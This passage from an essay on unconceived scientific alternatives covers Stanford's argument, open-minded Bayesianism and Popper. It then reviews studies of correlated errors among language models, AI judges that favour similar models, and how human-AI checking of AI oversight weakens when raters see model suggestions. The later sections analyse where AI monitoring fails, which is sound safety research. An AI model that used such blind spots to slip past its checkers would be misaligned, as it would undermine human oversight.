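Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. He therefore argues that we should use these theories as instruments for prediction and control without believing their descriptions of nature's hidden workings.

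The second premise comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In mathematics, if one of two contradictory statements is false, the other must be true. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes Duhem's doubt that two hypotheses in physics are ever such strict alternatives. In Duhem's example, an experiment that rules out light being a stream of particles does not prove that light is a wave, because it may be something else.

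Most of Stanford's detailed evidence for the third premise comes from biology. *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* notes that this is unusual, since philosophers in this debate have mostly discussed physics. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the child. On this theory, a parent's nose helps cause the child's nose. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that both noses might develop from the same inherited material. August Weismann did think of this, but he supposed that the material is divided as the embryo grows, so that a skin cell keeps only the part it needs. He missed the possibility that nearly every cell keeps all the material and different cells use different parts of it, as biologists now believe.

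Stanford adds a long list of similar changes in mechanics, chemistry, heat, light and the study of disease. According to an older argument, the "pessimistic induction", many successful theories turned out to be false, so ours are probably false too. The usual reply is that modern theories are much better than the old ones. Stanford's argument is about the theorists, and a better theory does not by itself show that they have become better at imagining rival theories.

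### Bigger communities and selected failures

A scientific community may think of possibilities that an individual such as Darwin would miss. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) discusses this kind of criticism. Science today also has far more researchers than in Darwin's time, from more countries, with better instruments and computers that can search through possibilities. If these differences let scientists today think of alternatives that earlier scientists would have missed, the fourth premise fails.

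Stanford replies that the historical failures were failures of communities, since nobody else in Darwin's day had supplied the missing theory either. He also doubts that modern science encourages more radical ideas. Gentlemen of independent means could pursue any theory they liked. A professional scientist, however, needs grants from committees of established colleagues and may work for years on a project too large and expensive to risk on a strange idea. Both effects are plausible. Which is stronger depends on how many serious alternatives each system produces, and unproposed theories are hard to count.

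The second objection is that the record of failures is a selected sample. A historian looking for overturned theories will find plenty, but their number is a poor guide to how often elimination fails unless the historian also counts the theories that survived. Someone who studied only Vulcan would conclude that astronomers should never infer a planet from a disturbed orbit. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that history gives no evidence of plausible missing rivals in particular domains, and that science may in the long run gather evidence that there are none. But it accepts that realists, who believe that our best theories are roughly true, still have to provide that evidence.

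Stanford answers partly by pointing to the breadth of his list and partly by limiting his conclusion to fundamental theories of things far removed from observation. His argument gives no reason to doubt that Neptune exists. This helps, but his list still consists of theories that were later rejected. Theories that have survived are hard to classify, because they may be rejected later. Newtonian mechanics would have counted as a success for reasoning by elimination in any survey before 1900. The history therefore supports a warning about fundamental theories much better than it supports any particular probability that one of them is false.

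Other realists believe only parts of a theory. Newton's equations are still excellent approximations almost everywhere, so perhaps scientists should believe the parts that a theory's successful predictions depend on. Stanford objects that people choose these parts with hindsight. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, whose equations for electricity and magnetism physicists still use, was sure that a material ether filled space and carried light. Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, tries to reduce the number of rivals worth worrying about by appealing to the unifications that scientists expect between theories and the inconsistencies they can avoid.

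### A probability for "none of the above"

A Bayesian scientist might reserve some probability for theories nobody has stated yet. Without such a reserve, general relativity would have stayed at a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. The philosopher Clark Glymour described a second difficulty in 1980, which also applies to Mercury. Physicists reasonably took the excess as strong support for Einstein, but astronomers had taken it into account long before 1915, and evidence that a learner has already used cannot change her probabilities again.

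In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested a catch-all hypothesis to cover every theory not yet seriously proposed, but advised against giving it a numerical probability. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) develops his idea with the example of a food inspector. She assumes that each dish from a clean kitchen has a 1% chance of being infected with salmonella, and each dish from a dirty kitchen a 20% chance. She tests five dishes, and all are positive.

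The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is clean, and 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, if it is dirty. By Bayes' rule with equal priors, "dirty" is more than three million times as probable as "clean". But five positives were very unlikely even from a dirty kitchen, so the inspector begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated.

Suppose she had set aside 10% of her belief for the catch-all and split the rest equally. To update, she would need the catch-all's *likelihood*, the probability of five positives if the catch-all is true. If that were 1, the catch-all would rise to 99.9%, and if it were one in a million, it would fall to 0.07%. She cannot tell which likelihood is right. The catch-all includes contaminated strips, a faulty reader that reports every dish as clean, and causes she has never imagined. Its likelihood would be an average of their predictions,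 weighted by their plausibility, and she cannot weight hypotheses she has not formulated.

A scientist can still compare the hypotheses on her list, because the unknown numbers cancel when she divides one hypothesis's probability by another's. Wenmackers and Romeijn base their *open-minded Bayesianism* on this fact and describe three versions of the approach.

The "vocal" version writes symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood and carries them through every calculation. The "silent" version leaves the catch-all out and treats every probability as conditional on the present list, so "dirty" is nearly certain only on the assumption that the strips work and the kitchen is either clean or dirty. When a new hypothesis arrives, a silent learner may give it any current probability she likes and shrinks the others in proportion. A hybrid learner also leaves the catch-all out until a new hypothesis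 arrives, but then gives it part of the catch-all's prior, as if she had thought of it at the start, and works out how well it fits all the evidence so far.

If the inspector gives contaminated strips the same prior as the other two hypotheses, the old results make contamination 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Similarly, a hybrid astronomer in 1915 could count the excess that Le Verrier had measured in 1859 as evidence for Einstein's theory.

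### New hypotheses that fit the past too well

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether a learner who can add the truth to her list of hypotheses ends up believing it. If new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, she becomes an ordinary Bayesian with the truth on her list, and the guarantee of Blackwell and Dubins applies again. If they never stop, every version of open-minded Bayesianism that Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed can fail.

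The silent version fails easily because the learner may keep giving a large probability to every new hypothesis. The hybrid version seems safer because new hypotheses have to share a limited reserve of probability. But a hypothesis invented after the fact can fit the past data perfectly.

For example, suppose a coin is fair and the gambler already has "fair" on her list, with a prior of one half. The other half is for newcomers, with a quarter for the first, an eighth for the second, and so on. Each newcomer assigns probability 1 to all the past flips, a 90% chance to heads on the next flip, and even odds to every flip after that. The tenth newcomer's prior is only 1 in 2,048. But if it arrives 20 flips after the ninth, every older hypothesis has given those 20 flips a probability of less than one in 500,000, while the newcomer gives them a probability of 1. So more than 99% of her belief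 moves to the newcomer, and she forecasts heads at nearly 90%.

She soon loses faith in it, but an eleventh theory arrives after a slightly longer wait and has the same effect. Her forecasts never settle at one half, even though the true theory was on her list from the start. The philosopher John Earman had worried that later theories would get priors too small to give them a chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that new theories will collect too much probability.

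Their repair is a *forward-looking* learner, who treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the earlier data exactly as well as her own forecasts did. Its probability on arrival then equals its prior. The tenth new hypothesis would start with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 and move her next forecast by about 0.0002. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, her forecasts for the next flip converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, whatever rule produces the new hypotheses. They suspect that the same holds for forecasts about the whole future, but have not proved it.

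The drawback of this repair is that a forward-looking astronomer in 1915 would give Einstein no credit for Mercury and would wait for new evidence, such as the bending of starlight that expeditions measured during the 1919 eclipse. Similarly, the inspector would have to test another dish with fresh strips. Ignoring old evidence is sensible when a hypothesis was made to fit it, but Einstein's formula contains no number he could have adjusted to get 43 arcseconds per century. A learner who could tell these two kinds of theory apart would do better than one who ignores all old evidence, though she would need some measure of how freely each theory could have been fitted.

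### When every hypothesis does badly

These rules cover only how a learner should respond once someone proposes a new hypothesis, not how to come up with one. Practical writers therefore concentrate on when and where to look for new hypotheses.

The usual advice is to search harder for other hypotheses when every one on the list does badly. *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, by a professional forecaster, recommends watching for events that had very low probability under one's model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on reasoning have many readers among forecasters, calls a similar habit noticing one's confusion. But a low probability alone is a poor reason to suspect that a hypothesis is missing. Any particular sequence of 100 fair flips has a probability below one in 10³⁰, and it gives no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Wenmackers and Romeijn add the condition that some other result,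 which seemed possible beforehand, was much more probable under the hypotheses. The inspector's five positives meet this condition, since even a dirty kitchen had a 33% chance of producing none and only a 0.032% chance of producing five. Predictive checks, like those in the voter study, make the same comparison more systematically.

The memo also advises forecasters to state where a model applies. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will win an election may apply only if he faces Donald Trump. Listing every possibility in advance tends to become messy or too abstract, so the memo instead recommends watching events closely for new hypotheses and being able to act quickly when something unexpected happens. It notes that all these measures take considerable resources and that none of them solves the problem.

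Fuchs (2026), in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence*, offers a way to search when there are too many possibilities to list. The researcher starts with a few hypotheses spread widely over the whole range, uses the data to find the most promising region, and then adds finer hypotheses there. This would help the gambler, who could begin with biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. But it would not have led anyone from Newton to Einstein, because it requires a description of the whole range in advance. Le Verrier did notice that his theory was failing and searched harder, but he looked for planets rather than a new theory.

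### Conjecture, criticism and the reach of explanation

Karl Popper built his philosophy of science around conjecture. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he denied that scientists derive theories from data. He argued that they make bold conjectures, deduce what each one rules out, and look for counterexamples. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

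Like a predictive check, this method can reject every theory on the list. Popper also allowed scientists to save a theory by adding an assumption, provided the assumption could be tested separately. Neptune and Vulcan both met this standard, because astronomers could work out from each hypothesis where to point a telescope. Vulcan failed its tests, which left an excess that no theory explained. Popper thought that the act of inventing a theory was a matter for psychology, not logic.

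The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. He claims that any mind or machine that can create and criticise explanations has a similar universality. Anyone who runs short of memory or speed can get help from notebooks, colleagues and computers. Deutsch accepts that people will always be wrong about many things, but holds that no particular problem is permanently beyond them.

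People are finite as well. On a generous estimate, each of eight billion people can store 10¹⁶ bits, for a total of 8 × 10²⁵. A system needs about 1.5 × 10²⁶ bits to be able to represent every yes/no function of 87 yes/no inputs. The whole community therefore has representational blind spots, even with its libraries and computers. If its way of forming predictions could be written as a program, Putnam's argument would also supply a pattern that the community never learns.

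Deutsch can fairly answer that nearly all those missing functions have no pattern to explain. But people can be capable of understanding a theory that none of them has thought of. General relativity was not among the hypotheses that astronomers compared in 1859, yet people with the same kind of brain learned it two generations later. In an 1854 lecture, Bernhard Riemann had even presented the geometry that Einstein would need, five years before Le Verrier announced his search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit.

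## Experiments on people and models checking each other

People and machines both have blind spots, so each might catch what the other misses. How much a second checker helps depends on how far its blind spots differ from the first one's. Suppose, for illustration, that two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in a set of documents. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the errors get past both. If the second checker misses 60% of the errors the first one misses, 6% get past both. A weaker second checker that misses 30% of all errors, including 30% of those the first one misses, would do better, with only 3% getting past both.

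Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. When each checker misses a fraction m of the errors, the fraction that gets past both is

m² + φ · m(1 − m)

With m at 10%, a joint miss rate of 6% corresponds to a φ of about 0.56.

This arithmetic assumes that somebody acts on every warning from either checker, including the false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of the good documents, and these mistakes are unrelated, together they flag nearly 10%. If the checkers give answers instead of warnings and their answers differ, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

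### How often models make the same mistake

The cheapest way to check a language model's answer is to get a second answer from another language model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different such answers are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

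When two models both missed a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

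Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and if the answer key is mistaken, two models that agree on the right answer are counted as making the same error. Comparing the models' agreement with random guessing therefore overstates how much of it comes from the models themselves. But whatever the cause, someone who trusts an answer because two models agree on it gets no warning when both are wrong.

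Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000. On one of these questions all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a vote among 15 models. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

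Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared errors account for only part of the difference, because the firms all had the same job description and even perfect rankings would have overlapped. But if one model underrates an applicant, a different model at the next firm may make the same mistake.

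### Models that grade and train other models

Developers often have one model grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. It will also mark down a better model for right answers to questions the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

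Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity to study this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, even if their errors are unrelated. An agreement of 82% therefore says nothing about shared blind spots. A standard correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

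If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of only its first choice.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama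 model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

Differences between models also help in training. In *weak-to-strong* training, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the small models that supervised them. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' errors differed more. This relationship weakened but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

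Goel and colleagues tested whether such gains come only from the labels bringing out knowledge the larger model already has. They trained the larger models on the true labels and looked at the test questions those models still got wrong. Of these questions, the student trained on the small supervisor's labels correctly answered 42% of the ones the supervisor had got right, so the student had also gained knowledge from the supervisor.

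Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers don't know why, and they could not test whether making models less alike would improve supervision, because nobody has a reliable way to do that without making the models worse. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but a recent comparison that includes people shows that models' mistakes still overlap.

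### People's errors and models' errors

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions that arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether a plan is safe to carry out or whether a model is being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer, which was right on 62.5% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If the same correlations held for two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, a person and a model would both miss 4.7% of errors, and two models would both miss 6.4%.

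*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for 89 items, comparing specially trained models with a majority of senior experts. The last column of the table shows how often both would have been wrong if their errors had been unrelated.

| Comparison | Both right | Only people right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were unrelated |
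|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and Sonnet, 3,957 questions | 49.8% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| Senior experts and trained models, 89 items | 27.0% | 14.6% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 21.7% |

The experts' errors were almost unrelated to the models' errors, but 89 items are too few to be sure. The experts were right on only 37 of them. In both comparisons, someone who always knew whom to believe would have been right on about 78% of the items.

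People and models can also differ in which problems they get wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared them on puzzles from a collection called ARC. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model setup. The model setups had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but three of the four were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so these figures overstate how alike separate models are.

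To find out what had gone wrong in each case, LeGris and colleagues had a language model edit a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle. They ran every edited program and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer. This worked for about half of the human errors and slightly more than half of the machine errors. People and models tend to fail on different puzzles, but often in similar ways. The most common type of error for both was relying on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape red and the others blue. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. For models that outscored people, a classifier could barely tell from the edited programs whether a person or a machine had made the error.

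People and language models may have trouble with the same everyday reasoning questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on short scenes. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder, both people and models often gave the wrong answer. People averaged 71% across the test. The model that most resembled them, a small one from Google, averaged only 61%, but it tended to score lower on the same categories of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. A second group of participants tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't explain people's mistakes. A person checking that small model's answers would probably miss many of its errors.

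The most accurate models in this study, which scored up to 90%, resembled people less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, and add that people have blind spots too. If they are right, people will still help catch a strong model's stranger mistakes, but there will be fewer mistakes to catch, and a reviewer much less accurate than the model will raise many false objections.

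### People and models deciding together

People and models that make different errors can correct each other, but they must still work out which answer to use. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

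The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single research group, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
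| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the advice. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for overruling the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Combinations did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose from a list, although the gain for creative tasks (g = 0.19) was not significantly different from zero.

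These averages compare each team with the better of its two members, but in practice someone has to find out which one is better. Still, newer systems have not reversed the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the team again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this was an association across studies that differed in many other ways.

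This second review has a weakness relevant to the subject, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and used a model from a different family to check more. They acknowledge that models from different families may make the same errors, and that larger independent checks are needed. The same three people produced both reviews, so the second is not an independent replication.

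In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions separately. A program then chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the combination on 69.3%. On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so the combination missed most of the possible gain. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and a rule that consults people only when the model is unsure will never send them the questions it gets wrong while confident.

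Shi and colleagues had no more success on their larger set of questions. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers, and for each they used the selection rule that worked best in hindsight. The average result was still 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

Showing people a model's suggestions first can remove the independence that makes their judgement useful. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short argument for each. Raters became more accurate on questions that Sonnet got right when working alone, but their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. The share of all questions on which a person could have corrected the model therefore dropped from 12.7% to about 7%, while people's overall accuracy hardly changed. A second method,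 which split questions into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy by two points but also reduced corrections, partly because the model had already filled in most of the parts. Raters' accuracy at recognising dangerous plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the changes. But Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern. When people saw the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at questions where the model was wrong. An organisation that wants a person as an outside check should therefore record her answer before she sees the model's, though showing her the suggestions may be better if it only wants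 her to answer more questions correctly.

### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Machines can fill gaps in human knowledge too. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had found ideas that the best human players lacked, and whether those players could learn them.

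Schut and colleagues used an optimisation method to find vectors inside AlphaZero's network that represent concepts, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the later journal version of their paper. They kept the concepts that were both new and teachable, and taught these to four grandmasters using chess positions that contained them. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmasters did learn the new concepts, though four players are too few to show how much a typical expert would gain.

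Centuries of human play had not led anyone to these concepts, but the grandmasters could learn them from examples, so their blind spot came from experience rather than from a limit on what they could learn. The study provides little evidence about ideas that people could not learn, because the researchers had removed concepts that were not teachable. In the attack on KataGo, people also contributed by extracting a general plan from games that a program had won. In both cases the second player was useful because it had learned from different games.

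### Whether machines can form theories

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued for something close to the view that only people can think of new theories. If that were true, people would be indispensable as checkers, because machines could never supply a missing hypothesis. Felin and Holweg say that a language model predicts from past data, whereas people form causal theories that the data do not yet support, then run experiments to create the data they need. In 1900, the record of failed attempts gave little reason to expect powered flight, but the Wright brothers believed it was possible, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and tested solutions to each. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when the Church tried Galileo. It would presumably have sided with the majority and put the Earth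 at the centre.

However, most scholars of 1633 would have given the same answer, so the example compares an ordinary machine with an extraordinary person. AlphaZero also shows that a machine need not be limited to what people have recorded, because it produced its own data by playing. But chess has fixed rules, and trying a move takes very little time or material, unlike testing a flying machine. The argument is therefore strongest against a system that only reads, and weaker against one that can run experiments.

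Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their argument concerns *ergodic* processes, in which the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. In a non-ergodic example they borrow, a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round, so $1 becomes about $131 after 100 rounds. But a typical gambler, who wins 50 rounds and loses 50, ends up with about half a cent.

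A model trained on earlier data is reliable later only if the later data resemble the earlier data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that this condition always fails for human thought and its surroundings, because they are complex and not ergodic, and that no adequate model of human intelligence is therefore possible. They reject two theoretical replies. The first relies on the universal approximation theorem, but they point out that the theorem assumes a fixed function and does not show that training will find the right network. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. They answer that this principle is unproven and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved.

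Both answers are reasonable, but they don't establish impossibility. The coin with doubling runs also had no stable long-run average, yet guessing that each flip would match the last was wrong only once per run. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that simple examples don't carry over to complex systems. But human scientists also learn from a single history, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it, and they still find theories that work. It is unclear why the lack of a guarantee must prevent machines from doing the same. A machine also doesn't need to simulate a brain to propose a good theory.

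Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising test scores as evidence of intelligence. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found that several models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate scores, while tests that reject correct programs lower them. The audit was therefore good evidence against trusting the benchmark, but weaker evidence that the models lacked programming ability.

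Research results make a better test than benchmark scores, at least when someone else can check them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. Anyone can repeat the check, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI or its model that these proofs are valid. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

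A correct proof of a new theorem goes beyond repeating the training data, which counts against the simplest version of Felin and Holweg's argument. But proving a statement someone else posed is different from thinking of a new kind of explanation, as Einstein did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to testing the latter. AI agents received research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot show what machines will be able to do, but they suggest that building and running an experiment is easier for present systems than producing research that experts on the question accept.

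### A human check or a different one

Any outside checker can help if it can represent something the learner cannot, or has learned something the learner has not. The counting argument does not require the checker to be human. Lean, a proof checker, can reject a false step that both a model and a tired mathematician would accept. LeGris and colleagues had a language model suggest explanations of people's errors as programs, then ran each program to see whether it worked. Neither check requires judgement or depends on the language model being right. Telescope observations similarly tested Le Verrier's predictions of two planets.

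Such instruments check only what someone has stated precisely. Much of what supervisors need to know, such as whether a conversation is deceptive, has no equivalent of a Lean proof, so the choice of checker is often between a person and another model. On Shi and colleagues' questions, a model's errors differed more from people's than from a second model's, which favours using people as checkers. This may change as models change, and it already varies by subject. When detecting deception, people were relatively often right where the model was wrong. The reverse was common on questions about bias and fairness, where help from a model raised raters' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

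An individual's opinion on a moral topic is not always the standard of correctness. On the fairness questions, the raters' answers counted as wrong because they differed from reference answers that researchers had already accepted. But those reference answers also depended on human judgements about what fairness requires. Xu and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system behaves as people intend needs "human grounding", especially in unfamiliar situations where the system cannot reliably work out what people want.

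In these cases people provide a check with different limits, and their preferences also help determine which behaviour is right. When the woman in the robot experiments pushes the arm away from her body, a model might calculate the risk of a spill better than she can, and might even predict the push. But if she cares more about keeping her distance than about finishing the task quickly, whether the robot behaves rightly depends partly on that preference. Another model that gave her preference less weight would not be correcting an error she had made.

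Many practical decisions combine both kinds of question. A town considering a dam can use models and engineers to estimate how many floods the dam would prevent and which houses it would submerge. Whether the protection is worth losing the houses depends on what the residents value, including those who would have to move. Residents may be mistaken about the floods, and better forecasts could change their minds. They may also disagree, so the town needs a fair way to decide as well as accurate predictions of what each resident would say.
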